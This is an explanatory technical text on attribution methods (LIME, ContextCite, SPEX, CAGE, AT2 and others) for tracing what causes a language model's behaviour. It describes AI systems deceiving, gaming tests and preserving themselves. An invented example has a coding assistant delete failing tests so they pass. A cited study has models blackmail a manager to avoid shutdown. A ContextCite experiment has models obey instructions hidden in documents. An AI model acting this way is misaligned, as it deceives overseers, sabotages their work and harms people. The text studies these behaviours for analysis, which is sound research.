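The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance D grows. For text, D is the cosine distance, which is 1 − √(k/n) for a copy that keeps k of n units. In a window of ten units with σ = 0.5, a copy missing one unit is at distance 0.05 and has weight 0.99, a copy missing five is at 0.29 and has weight 0.71, and a copy missing eight is at 0.55 and has weight 0.29.

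Finally, LIME looks for the linear model that minimises

LIME chooses b and w to minimise Σ π(z) × [ v(z) − (b + Σ wᵢzᵢ) ]² + Ω(w), where the first sum runs over the copies z and the second over the units i.

Here v(z) is the behaviour score of the copy, and zᵢ is 1 if the copy contains unit i and 0 otherwise. The intercept b is the surrogate's prediction for an empty window, and the coefficient wᵢ is the attribution of unit i. The last term, Ω, penalises complicated explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues let at most K units have nonzero coefficients. Finding the best K units exactly would take too long, so they select them with the Lasso, a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero. They then refit the coefficients of the selected units by ordinary least squares.

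### What each setting does

LIME's coefficients become more stable as the number of perturbed copies of the input increases. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees, which took less than three seconds on a laptop. For a language model with 100 sampled replies per copy, 5,000 copies require 500,000 replies.

With a narrow kernel, the fit depends almost entirely on copies of the input with few units missing, while a wide kernel weights all copies nearly equally.

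**Regularisation.** A small K gives a short explanation, but a unit left out may still have an effect. If two phrases have the same effect and K is 1, the Lasso selects one of them arbitrarily.

The original LIME method can remove any number of units at once. Copies that lack most of the window give little information about the effects of small edits, and may be too garbled for the model to reply sensibly.

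The intercept also matters, although the published formula leaves it out. Without an intercept, the surrogate has to predict log-odds of 0, an even chance of agreement, for the empty window. In the landlord case the measured value is −3, so the coefficients have to make up for the difference.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out two limits of LIME. First, it explains predictions by the presence or absence of parts of the input, which can't express every cause. For example, no patch of an image explains why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". In a conversation, the same holds for the tone of a message or the language it is in. Second, if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no linear explanation will be faithful. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the model on the perturbed copies of the input and reporting the result to the user.

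### The two phrases again

Suppose LIME gives the full text a weight of 1, each copy missing one of the two phrases in the landlord message a weight of 0.5, and the copy missing both a weight of 0.1. Each phrase then gets a coefficient of 4.8 if the model agrees only when both are present, and 1.2 if either phrase is enough. With equal weights, the coefficient is 3 in both cases, which equals the Shapley value.

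The weights separate the two cases because the copies with one phrase missing now count for more than the empty one. Stronger locality moves the coefficients towards the leave-one-out scores, which are 6 if both phrases are needed and 0 if either suffices:

| Weight with one phrase missing | Weight with both missing | Coefficient, both needed | Coefficient, either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
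| 0.92 | 0.37 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.71 | 0.02 | 5.8 | 0.2 |

The second and fourth rows use the exponential kernel with widths of 1 and 0.5. The language model is the same in every row, so a coefficient of 3.9 or 5.8 reflects the analyst's choice of width as much as the influence of the phrase. Fitting the surrogate at two widths is more useful because a coefficient that grows as the kernel narrows suggests that the unit works together with other units, while one that shrinks suggests that other text can replace it.

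The coefficients also don't add up to the change in log-odds. With the weights 1, 0.5 and 0.1, they sum to 9.6 if both phrases are needed and 2.4 if either suffices, although the log-odds rose by 6 in both cases. For the window with neither phrase, the surrogate predicts log-odds of −7 in the first case and +1 in the second, while the measured value is −3. A local surrogate is therefore a poor guide to what happens when the whole window is removed.

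Leaving out the intercept distorts the coefficients more. They become 0.6 when both phrases are needed and 1.8 when either one is enough, which reverses the order of the two cases.

### C-LIME and coarse-to-fine attribution

Monteiro Paes and colleagues adapted LIME to generated text as part of a framework called MExGen. Their version, C-LIME, makes ten copies per unit, so a window of 20 units needs 200 copies instead of thousands. It removes at most three units from any copy, or two when the units are the sentences of a short paragraph. (Other work uses the same name for an unrelated variant of LIME for continuous data.)

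C-LIME also drops the exponential kernel. It gives the same total weight to each number of removed units, from zero to the maximum, and divides that weight equally among the copies with that many units removed. It uses no regularisation, so every unit receives a score and the analyst can rank them all.

Locality now comes mainly from the cap on removals, and the fit is more local when the window is longer. Suppose the two phrases are units in a window of ten, the other eight have no effect, and the fit includes every copy with up to three units missing. Each phrase scores 5.1 if both are needed and 0.9 if either suffices. If the window contains only the two phrases, the method can remove both, and each phrase scores 3 in both cases. C-LIME therefore separates the two cases only if the window is considerably larger than the cap.

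C-LIME can remove distant units together, which Local Shapley can't. If a user gives the same excuse at the start and end of a long message, some of C-LIME's altered copies of the message will lack both. If the excuse appears four times, no copy will lack all four, so each will score about zero.

For long inputs, MExGen scores coarse units of text first, then finer ones. It starts by scoring whole sentences and rescaling the scores to lie between −1 and 1. In the summarisation experiments, it then split up to three sentences into phrases, choosing sentences whose absolute score exceeded a threshold (between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on the model and the method). A grammatical parser finds the phrases, each at most ten words long. MExGen keeps the other sentences whole and recomputes the scores for all the sentences and phrases together.

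If three of 30 sentences meet the threshold and each sentence has four phrases, the two passes take 690 copies, compared with 1,200 for scoring every phrase directly. The threshold is relative to the highest score, so at least one sentence always meets it, even if none has much influence. Before splitting any sentences into phrases, the analyst should check that the largest unscaled score is a substantial part of the change.

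Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tried a more natural way to remove words, replacing them with suggestions from BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. They found no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string. They worked on summaries and answers, where a gap in the source text may do less harm than a gap in the message the model is answering.

### ContextCite

Chatbots often answer from documents that a search tool has placed in their context. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) try to find the sentences in such documents that cause a model to write a given statement. They distinguish these from sentences that support the statement. If the model misreads a fact, the documents don't support what it wrote, but the misread sentence still caused it.

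ContextCite makes shortened copies of the context by deleting each sentence independently with probability 1/2, then computes the probability of the original statement given each copy. It converts these probabilities to log-odds and fits a linear model to them with the Lasso, weighting all copies equally. The experiments used 32 to 256 copies, and 32 were enough to match or beat the other methods tested, including leave-one-out and scores derived from the model's attention.

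In one example, 32 copies yielded scores for 98 sentences about the weather in Antarctica. Ordinary regression can't estimate 98 coefficients from 32 measurements, but the Lasso can succeed if most of the coefficients are zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that usually only a few sentences matter for any one statement. In theory, the number of copies needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only logarithmically with the total number of sentences. In the Antarctica example, two sentences mattered, and the effect of removing both was roughly the sum of their separate effects.

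With equal weights, the surrogate approximates the model's behaviour across all deletions, and the typical copy lacks half of the text. An equally weighted regression fitted to all coalitions without a penalty returns the Banzhaf values. It therefore gives the two phrases 3 each, whether both are needed or either one is enough. Like Banzhaf values, it handles long phrases poorly, because only one copy in 1,024 contains all of a ten-word phrase.

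ContextCite still matched or beat the alternatives when it used single words as units instead of sentences, but it predicted the effect of deletions less accurately. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because a statement depends on many words, or because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

The three methods differ mainly in how they use the same few settings:

| Setting | LIME | C-LIME | ContextCite |
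|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | Thousands | 10 per unit | 32 to 256 |
| Units removed per copy | Any number | At most 2 or 3 | About half |
| Weights | Higher for closer copies | Same total for each number removed | Equal |
| Regularisation | Lasso selects K units, then a new fit | None | Lasso |

LIME refits the selected units without the Lasso penalty, but ContextCite uses the Lasso's coefficients directly. The penalty shrinks these coefficients towards zero, so their ranking is more reliable than their size.

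One ContextCite experiment comes close to explaining a sudden change in behaviour. An attacker hides an instruction in a document, and the model obeys it instead of answering the question. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first in more than 95% of cases overall, but most of those cases were 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, where it did so in 90. On two sets of about 20 attacks each against the smaller Phi-3-mini, the rates were 90% and 85%.

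In one of the apparent failures, the researchers had inserted text into a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, New York, to make the model refuse to summarise it. The model refused, but the sentence ContextCite ranked highest was about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. The researchers then found that the model refused even without the inserted text. ContextCite had identified a cause they hadn't expected, which they could confirm only by running the model on the original article.

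Like leave-one-out, ContextCite has trouble when many sentences contain the same information. Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the others. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a few copies out of the fit and checking whether the surrogate predicts their scores.

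### Distances and prompt components

Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, keep LIME's weighted linear model but change how it measures distance. Their method makes small edits to the prompt and compares texts by Word Mover's Distance, the smallest total distance the words of one text must move in an embedding space to become the words of the other. Edited prompts closer to the original get more weight. The behaviour score is also a distance, measured between the language model's outputs for the original and edited prompts, so the method needs no classifier.

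Like other similarity scores, this one has no direction and can stay small when the behaviour reverses. Dehghani and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 2.1, all long superseded. For a change between refusing and agreeing, it makes more sense to keep the log-odds of agreement as the score and use the new distance only for the weights.

Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, treat a prompt as a series of slots. Each slot can stay empty or hold one of several texts, and the regression has one variable for each text. They asked Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B to complete "3+2=" after prompts that combined one of seven instructions, or none, with any subset of ten worked examples, five of which were wrong. They ran all 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 possible prompts. They scored each prompt by comparing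 the probability of "5" after it with the probability after the bare question.

Wrong examples made both models worse, and correct examples didn't always help. The instructions had inconsistent effects. For example, telling a model to do the opposite of what the task required did not reliably hurt it. The individual components explained 72% of the variation for Mistral-7B and 77% for GPT-OSS-20B. The study read the probabilities directly from the models and ran every combination, so the rest can't be sampling noise, and nearly all of it must come from interactions between components. Adding variables for pairs or larger groups can capture these interactions, and Lauziere and colleagues include such a variable only if the smaller groups it contains are already in the surrogate model.

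Slots avoid a problem in the landlord case, where removing a message can leave a conversation that the chat format doesn't accept. One slot could hold the placeholder message, a plea about a deadline, or a neutral "Okay, thanks." Another could hold a firm or a hesitant refusal by the assistant. All six combinations are normal conversations, and each coefficient measures the effect of one wording relative to another.

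### Can a sum of weights describe a transformer?

All these surrogates predict the score by adding up one number per unit. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) that transformers, the neural networks behind almost all current language models, can't compute such a sum exactly.

The proof starts with a one-layer model that has no information about token positions. Each attention head takes a weighted average of the tokens' vectors, with weights that add up to 1. If a text consists of one token repeated, the vectors are identical, so their average is the same whether the token occurs once or fifty times. The rest of the network therefore receives the same input and produces the same output. In an additive model, each further occurrence adds the token's weight, so the output keeps changing unless the weight is zero. The only additive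 functions that such a transformer can represent are constant or depend on the first token alone. The argument extends to several layers because each layer passes identical vectors to the next.

Real models do receive information about position, so they could in principle count repetitions. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size can't learn to undo the averaging for every possible text, and they tested this on unmodified models. They trained transformers on random texts drawn from a ten-word vocabulary, with labels that followed an exactly additive rule. When they repeated the word "perfect" more and more times, the output barely changed, although the rule required it to rise steadily. Simple networks without attention learned the rule well. However, a text made of one repeated word is rare among random texts, so the test also measures how the models handle unfamiliar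 input.

The theorem rules out an additive formula that is exact for every text up to a given length. LIME needs only an approximation for altered copies of one text, most of them close to the original. Suppose a model averages the values of ten tokens, one worth 10 and nine worth 0, so that its output is 1. Deleting one of the zero-valued tokens raises the output to 10/9, or about 1.11. An additive model fitted to that change predicts 1.22 after two such deletions, when the true value is 1.25, and 1.56 after five, when the true value is 2. The additive fit is good near the original text and poor further away, which is a reason to cap the number of removals.

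Deletion also has a side effect in this example. Each neutral token gets a score of −0.11 because its presence dilutes the effect of the token that matters. Replacing a neutral token with another neutral token, instead of deleting it, would give it a score of 0.

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate called SLALOM, which gives each token two numbers: a *value* v, its effect when it stands alone, and an *importance* s, which determines how much it counts beside other tokens. The predicted log-odds are

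Σ αᵢ v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σ exp(s(tⱼ)).

SLALOM gives each token a value and an importance, and predicts the model's output as the average of the values weighted by importance. In a film review, the word "the" had a positive value but a very low importance, so almost any other word could override it. Because the surrogate has only two numbers per token, fitting it takes few measurements. The fastest version learns the numbers from texts of two tokens each, and a more accurate version learns them from copies of the original text with a limited number of tokens removed. On texts with up to ten random tokens removed, SLALOM's prediction error was up to 70% lower than that of the closest competing method.

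The paper ranks tokens by a single number, v × exp(s), which it presents as proportional to the rate at which the output changes when a token fades out. Differentiating the formula gives (v − F) × exp(s) instead, where F is the output for the whole text, so the two agree only when F is 0. In the averaging example, the paper's number for a neutral token is 0, but deleting the token does change the output. After a sudden change the log-odds are often far from 0, so an analyst should use the version with F.

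Additive attributions can perform as well as SLALOM. On a test that deletes the highest-ranked tokens first, where lower scores are better, SLALOM and SHAP, which is additive, both averaged 0.032 over three models. LIME, which is also additive, did about as well on BERT and DistilBERT but much worse on GPT-2, where it scored 0.230 against SHAP's 0.042. Additivity can't explain LIME's poor result, because SHAP did best on GPT-2. GPT-2 is the only autoregressive model of the three, so the result is a reason for caution when using LIME on autoregressive models.

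SLALOM also can't describe every sudden change, because a weighted average always lies between its smallest and largest values. If either phrase in the landlord message is enough, SLALOM can match the measured scores as closely as the analyst likes by giving both phrases a value of 3 and a high importance. If both phrases are needed, each alone leaves the log-odds at −3, so each must have a value of −3, and no average of those values can reach +3.

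### Interactions and SPEX

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to show what scores for individual words miss. "Never" and "fails" are favourable only together, but methods such as SHAP give each word a positive score. SPEX also scores combinations of units, such as words.

It does this with a Fourier transform, which rewrites the behaviour score as a sum of one term for each combination T of units. The coefficient of T is

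F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| v(S), summed over all coalitions S,

where |S ∩ T| is the number of units that S and T share. In the two-phrase example, the coefficient of each single phrase is −1.5 whether both are needed or either suffices. The coefficient of the pair is a quarter of the interaction between the phrases: +1.5 if both are needed and −1.5 if either suffices.

The difficulty is the number of combinations, since a window of 100 units has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million combinations of five. Earlier methods computed a score for every combination up to a chosen size and became impractical beyond about 20 units. SPEX relies on the observation that only a few combinations have large coefficients, usually ones with fewer than five units. It chooses its altered copies so that the coefficients fall into groups and add up within each group. Most groups then contain at most one large coefficient.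 SPEX measures further copies in which it switches chosen units from present to absent or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if an odd number of the switched units belong to its combination, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the combination. An error-correcting code of the kind used in data transmission allows for noise.

Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to a modified version of the trolley problem, the ethical puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley from five people to one. In their version, the trolley is heading away from the five people, and pulling the lever may strain the user's muscles. GPT-4o mini nevertheless rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92% of the time. SHAP attributed this to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a strong interaction between both occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever".

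Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" in the text had little effect, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the error rate to nearly zero. An analyst relying on the SHAP scores would have changed the wrong thing, or at least not enough. They mention no comparison in which they replaced four other words, so any rewording of that size might have helped.

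SPEX needs about 20,000 copies for a window of 100 units. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They found that when a large combination of units has a strong effect, its smaller parts usually do too. For the strongest coefficients, on average more than 80% of the combinations obtained by dropping one unit were also among the strongest. Decision trees built one after another, each correcting the errors of the last, are good at learning such patterns. ProxySPEX trains these trees on the scores of random copies, then extracts the Fourier coefficients from them without running the language model again.

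The next table compares the number of copies different methods need. The ProxySPEX figures use the range the paper tested, from 2 to 8 times n log₂ n.

| Units in the window | All coalitions | C-LIME | ProxySPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 | 66 to 266 |
| 30 | About 1 billion | 300 | 294 to 1,178 |
| 100 | About 10³⁰ | 1,000 | 1,329 to 5,315 |

Teacher forcing takes one run of the model per copy, so even the largest number of copies in the ProxySPEX figures is feasible. Sampling 100 replies per copy takes between 29,000 and 118,000 replies for a window of 30 units.

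Whether adding interactions to the surrogate is worthwhile depends on how much the additive model leaves unexplained. The usual measure is R² on altered copies of the input that the surrogate hasn't seen, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average score. On four datasets, ProxySPEX's R² was roughly 15% to 25% higher than the Lasso's. With more copies, the Lasso stopped improving but ProxySPEX didn't. SPEX beat the Lasso only with a large number of copies. SHAP values, read as a linear prediction, had an R² below zero on this type of test.

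These figures describe random copies that lack about half of the text. An additive surrogate can do better on copies close to the original, as the averaging example showed. It therefore makes sense to fit the additive surrogate first and test it on copies kept out of the fit. If the errors are no larger than the sampling noise in the scores, interaction scores will add nothing. If they are larger, the analyst can take the five units with the highest scores and measure all 32 coalitions of them, keeping the rest of the window in place. This reveals every interaction among the five, but it misses any unit left out of the five because its separate effects cancel out. SPEX and ProxySPEX become useful when the window has dozens of units and no small group stands out.

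Both methods also need suitable units. If ten words work only as a complete phrase, and that phrase changes the log-odds by 6, all 1,024 combinations of the words have coefficients of the same size, about 0.006. This violates the assumption that few combinations matter, and Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can then fail. Treating the phrase as one unit leaves only two coefficients.

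## When the model reads its own earlier output

SHAP and LIME treat every unit of text in the context window the same way, regardless of who wrote it. In a conversation, the model wrote much of that text, and its own sentences often score highest when an analyst asks what led to a later one. Those scores can be accurate but misleading, because text further back in the conversation led the model to write those sentences.

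### One row of scores per output token

The procedure in *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* gives a table with one row of scores per output token when applied to a whole reply. The post leaves the reply's earlier tokens unaltered, but the analyst can remove and score those too.

This invented example shows four tokens from the assistant's reply to the landlord request. Each number is the fall in the token's log-probability when the analyst removes the text named in the column heading.

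| Token being explained | Original request | Placeholder message | "Sure" | "here" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 1.0 | 2.9 | | |
| "here" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.4 | |
| "is" | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| "letter" | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The placeholder message strongly affects "Sure" but has almost no effect on the other tokens, which are predictable from the request and the reply's earlier words.

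Many methods add up the rows to get one score per input. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which estimates influence from a model's internals, scores a span of output this way. Here the request totals 3.8 and the placeholder message 3.0, which hides that the message dominates the only row where the behaviour changes.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* describes a second loss. The methods it calls *row attributions* set the scores of the model's own tokens to zero before summing, which here discards the 2.4 and the 3.1. They also give every output token equal weight. To explain a change, the analyst should read the row for the token where the expected behaviour jumps and keep the columns for the model's own earlier text.

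### Direct and total effects

An input can influence a later reply in two ways. The model may read it again when it writes that reply, or the input may have shaped something the model wrote in between. The *direct effect* of a unit is the change in the behaviour when the analyst removes the unit and keeps all the generated text fixed. The *total effect* is the change when the analyst removes the unit and lets the model write everything after it again. If u is the unit, m is the text the model wrote between the unit and the behaviour, and p is the probability of the behaviour, then

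direct effect = p(u, m) − p(no u, m), with m as it stands in the transcript

total effect = Σ P(m | u) p(u, m) − Σ P(m | no u) p(no u, m), summed over every text m that the model could have written.

In an invented case, a user tells a coding assistant in turn 3, "Settle the small details yourself." In its reply, the assistant writes, "I'll treat the old tests as obsolete." In turn 5, the user asks it to get the project's tests to pass, and the assistant deletes the failing tests instead of repairing the code. Resampling the turn 5 reply with each piece of text present or absent gives these probabilities of deletion:

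| | Assistant's sentence present | Assistant's sentence absent |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction present | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| User's instruction removed | 0.89 | 0.03 |

With the text held fixed, removing the instruction lowers the log-odds of deletion by 0.1, and removing the assistant's sentence lowers them by 5.4. The Shapley values are 0.2 for the instruction and 5.5 for the sentence. LIME would give a similar result, because the analyst chooses whether each altered copy contains the sentence. None of these methods lets the instruction affect whether the assistant writes the sentence.

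Suppose the model writes the sentence 90% of the time with the instruction and 5% of the time without it. If the model regenerates its turn 3 reply, the probability of deletion is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.81 with the instruction and 0.05 × 0.89 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.07 without it. Removing the instruction therefore prevents the deletion in most runs, although it changes the probability by only 0.01 when the reply is held fixed.

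The two numbers are useful for different decisions. An operator who wants to stop the deletion in a conversation that has already reached turn 5 should correct the assistant's sentence, since removing the instruction by then would do almost nothing. A developer who wants to prevent such cases needs the total effect, which points to the instruction.

An analyst computing Shapley values for total effects should use only text from outside the model as units (the user's messages, the standing instructions and any documents). The model's replies can't be units because every coalition produces its own. Regenerating the replies for each coalition takes much more computation than scoring a fixed text, and the user's later messages may respond to replies that no longer exist. The analyst can keep those messages, which may make the conversation incoherent, or have a second model play the user, which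 makes the simulated user's reactions part of the total effect.

### Tracing influence backwards

It takes less compute to keep the transcript fixed and apply attribution repeatedly, first to the behaviour, then to the model's own sentences that scored highly, and so on back to text the model didn't write.

CAGE, the method in the *Attribution Graphs* paper, does this for a whole response at once. It sets negative scores in the full table to zero and rescales each row to sum to 1. Each number is then the share of a token's attribution that goes to one earlier token. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the influence that passes through it, and adding up all paths gives the total. If A is the matrix of shares and I the identity matrix, the totals are A(I − A)⁻¹. The paper also prints a step-by-step sum that, read literally, includes only paths with at most one intermediate token, so the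 matrix formula is the one to implement.

In the coding case, suppose 0.02 of the deletion's attribution goes to the instruction, 0.88 to the assistant's sentence and 0.10 to the latest request. If 0.80 of that sentence's own attribution goes to the instruction and 0.20 to the project's code, the instruction's total share for the deletion is 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.80 = 0.72.

Walker and Ewetz tested their CAGE method with five base methods on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they used maths problems padded with irrelevant sentences and checked whether the attribution spread evenly over the relevant ones. CAGE beat row attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. It also won every test in which they deleted the highest-ranked prompt sentences first and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell.

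Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured how much a model's own text hides the relevant input tokens. They gave Qwen-3 8B a task that required finding several facts in a long document, and compared correct answers given immediately with correct answers given after written reasoning. With reasoning, the share of attribution on the model's own tokens rose from about 80% to over 90%, and the share of relevant input tokens that ranked in the top tenth of the input by attribution fell from 26% to 9%.

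FlashTrace works on spans instead of single tokens. The first pass attributes the whole answer to everything before it. The second attributes the reasoning, weighting each reasoning token by its score from the first pass. FlashTrace then multiplies the input scores from the second pass by the share that the first pass gave to the reasoning, and adds the result to the input scores from the first pass. If the first pass gives the input 7% and the second gives it 20%, the input ends up with 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.20, or about 26%. The rest stays with the reasoning unless the analyst adds more passes.

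FlashTrace explained a 5,000-token span in under 20 seconds, while the fastest alternative took over 38 minutes. On tasks that require following a chain of variable assignments, it ranked 51–76% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth, and no other method exceeded 26%. On the hardest document-search task, the figure was below 8% for every method.

Pan and colleagues used a single extra pass in all their experiments and considered it sufficient. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample from models that answer questions about images. In one picture, a police officer's cap was important evidence. Direct attribution ranked it 164th of 176 image patches, following the strongest path through the reasoning ranked it 51st, and adding up all paths ranked it 2nd. This is one illustrative case, but the same problem should arise in text whenever an instruction slightly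 influences many of the model's sentences.

Setting negative scores to zero, as CAGE does, also removes useful information. If a standing instruction told the coding assistant never to delete files, the graph would not show that instruction's influence against the deletion. Walker and Ewetz removed negative scores because signed scores became unstable when multiplied along paths. *DeltaTrace* (2026) keeps the signs and combines each input token's effects on the reasoning and the answer into one score. With Qwen3.5-9B, it did better than FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks by one deletion measure and on 12 by another.

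The deletion tests of FlashTrace and of Yuan and colleagues' method remove parts of the input and then score the original reasoning and answer, without having the model generate a new response. They show which inputs the recorded text depends on, but not whether the model would have reached the same behaviour through different reasoning.

### A cheaper scorer for each step

Tracing requires a separate attribution at every step, so the cost of each one matters. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, reduce it with a method called AT2. Averaging the weights that a model's attention heads give to earlier tokens is a poor guide to influence in some models, because different heads do different things. AT2 instead learns one coefficient per head:

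score of a source = Σ θₕ × (average attention that head h pays to the source), summed over all heads h.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed a random half of the context 32 times for each of 2,000 examples and measured the log-odds of the original output each time. They chose the coefficients whose summed scores best correlated with these measurements. Training takes about 64,000 runs but happens only once per model. After that, scoring a new output takes less than half the time of one ordinary run, whereas a surrogate such as ContextCite needs at least 32 runs for every output.

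"Learning to Attribute with Attention" tests AT2 on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out its thoughts before it answers, and attributes each sentence of the answer to sentences or tokens in the thoughts and the context. AT2 did about as well as surrogates fitted separately to each example with many removals. It also did about as well when trained on examples from a general dataset as when trained on examples from the task at hand.

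Because its training keeps the output fixed, AT2 learns to predict direct effects. In the coding case, it would rank the assistant's sentence far above the user's instruction, as the methods it approximates do. It also needs the model's attention weights, which commercial services generally don't provide.

### Provenance collapse in long conversations

*Tokengeist*, by Tang and colleagues, applies recursive tracing to conversations in which an assistant also calls outside tools, such as a booking system. Once a reply has restated information, the model can rely on the restatement, and the original source gets little or no credit. Tang and colleagues call this problem *provenance collapse*.

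In the main example, an airline's assistant tells a customer that travel insurance will cover a full refund. One-pass attribution gives the highest score to the message just before that reply, which confirms the cancellation and doesn't mention insurance. Recursive tracing leads to an earlier reply in which the assistant worked out that the customer was eligible, and from there to the health reason the customer had given and the insurance entry in the booking record.

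The method starts from a span in a reply and scores every earlier sentence with some base method. Each turn gets the score of its best sentence, and the three highest turns go forward. What happens next depends on who wrote the turn:

- A user message or standing instruction ends the branch.
- An assistant reply becomes the next text to explain, using only what came before it.
- A tool result leads straight to the assistant's call that requested it, because a program wrote the result.

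Tracing continues for up to eight steps. The method then drops any link that scores less than 85% of the strongest link's score from the same turn.

Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 target spans in 685 conversations, 109 from ConFETTI, which covers tasks such as travel and banking, and 576 from TauBench, which simulates airline and retail customer service. The longest chain from a span to its origin has 17 steps. The main measure, *source recall*, is the share of original sources that a method reaches. This table gives average percentages over four small open-weight models.

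| Base method | ConFETTI, one pass | ConFETTI, recursive | TauBench, one pass | TauBench, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 33.7 | 91.9 | 15.4 | 86.9 |
| AT2 | 39.1 | 92.5 | 19.9 | 86.2 |
| AttnTrace (attention over random subsets of the context) | 46.8 | 86.6 | 28.1 | 64.8 |
| ContextCite | 39.1 | 83.9 | 24.0 | 78.2 |
| Similarity of meaning | 58.5 | 80.7 | 39.8 | 76.5 |

For average attention, source recall across models and datasets ranged from 11% to 38% with one pass and from 82% to 94% with recursion. A method can raise its recall by returning more turns, but a stricter measure that also penalises wrong links also rose with recursion, from 38.4 to 70.3 on ConFETTI and from 18.8 to 52.5 on TauBench. Linking tool results to the calls that requested them, without recursion, added at most 4 points of source recall on TauBench.

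The similarity-of-meaning method in the last row of the table compares the wording of sentences without using the language model, yet with recursion it finds about four fifths of the sources. High recall therefore shows that a method can trace information back through a transcript, but not that the model used that information.

The reference answers also come from language models. GPT-5.4 chose the target spans, and four OpenAI models independently wrote a chain of sources for each. Most of the final chains were ones on which at least two models agreed exactly. Three of the researchers reviewed 100 of GPT-5.4's chains and accepted 95, some with minor faults. For 52 disputed or borderline targets, one of them chose between the models' versions without knowing which model had written which. No person wrote a chain from scratch. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure agreement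 with these reference answers, not with the model's internal causes.

The benchmark's targets are mostly facts, such as a date, an amount or an order number. An assistant that starts to agree after two refusals isn't copying a fact, so the benchmark doesn't show whether tracing would find the instruction behind the assistant's sentence in the coding case. A related gap appears when a user asks to cancel a flight and a hotel, then says to cancel only the hotel, and the assistant cancels the flight anyway. The correct trace leads to the first request, the source of the mistake, and leaves out the ignored correction. An analyst would also want to know why the correction had so little effect.

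SHAP is not one of the base methods, but SHAP or LIME would work because the procedure needs only one score per earlier sentence. However, each step would require a full set of removals. With ContextCite, which ran the model 64 times per step, tracing one span took 23 seconds on ConFETTI and 70 seconds on TauBench, compared with about one second for attention.

### Resampling the model's own sentences

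Suppose tracing identifies the assistant's sentence about obsolete tests as decisive. Deleting it and scoring the rest of the transcript shows how much the recorded text depends on it. But if the model writes a new continuation after the deletion, it might express the same idea a few sentences later, and then removing the sentence does not change the behaviour.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues argue for this reason in *Thought Branches* (2025) that one written-out chain of reasoning is not enough to identify causes. They studied a scenario in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that a manager is having an affair and will shut it down within minutes. They collected 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail from each of four models. For each sentence, they had the model rewrite everything from that point 100 times. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance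 to explicit blackmail.

The basic measure of a sentence's importance compares the distribution of outcomes when the original sentence is present with the distribution when the model writes a sentence with a different meaning in its place. The difference is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. By this measure, all types of sentence looked about equally important.

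They then counted how many times they had to resample before an idea stayed out of the text, and called this count its *resilience*. They also recomputed importance using only the continuations in which the idea never came back. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four attempts and had close to zero importance, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan had much larger effects.

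The self-preservation result is more convincing than the result for plans, because the models blackmailed about as often in texts that never mentioned survival. The result for plans follows partly from how it was measured. A text that never mentions threatening the manager is unlikely to end in a threat, so selecting such texts also selects against blackmail.

In a second experiment, Macar and colleagues compared ways to alter the reasoning. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concern or an alternative course of action, which were handwritten, taken from another model, or taken from the same model in a different context. The average effect of all three kinds on the blackmail rate was close to zero. Sentences that the model itself had produced at that point, selected for the same meaning, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

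The immediate reactions differed less. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 11% of its own resampled sentences and 25–28% of the others, but it changed its plan after 67% of its own and 62–65% of the others. This suggests that, to remove a sentence the model wrote, an attribution method should replace it with another that the model could have written there, then let the model continue. A handwritten or neutral substitute may make the sentence look less important than it is.

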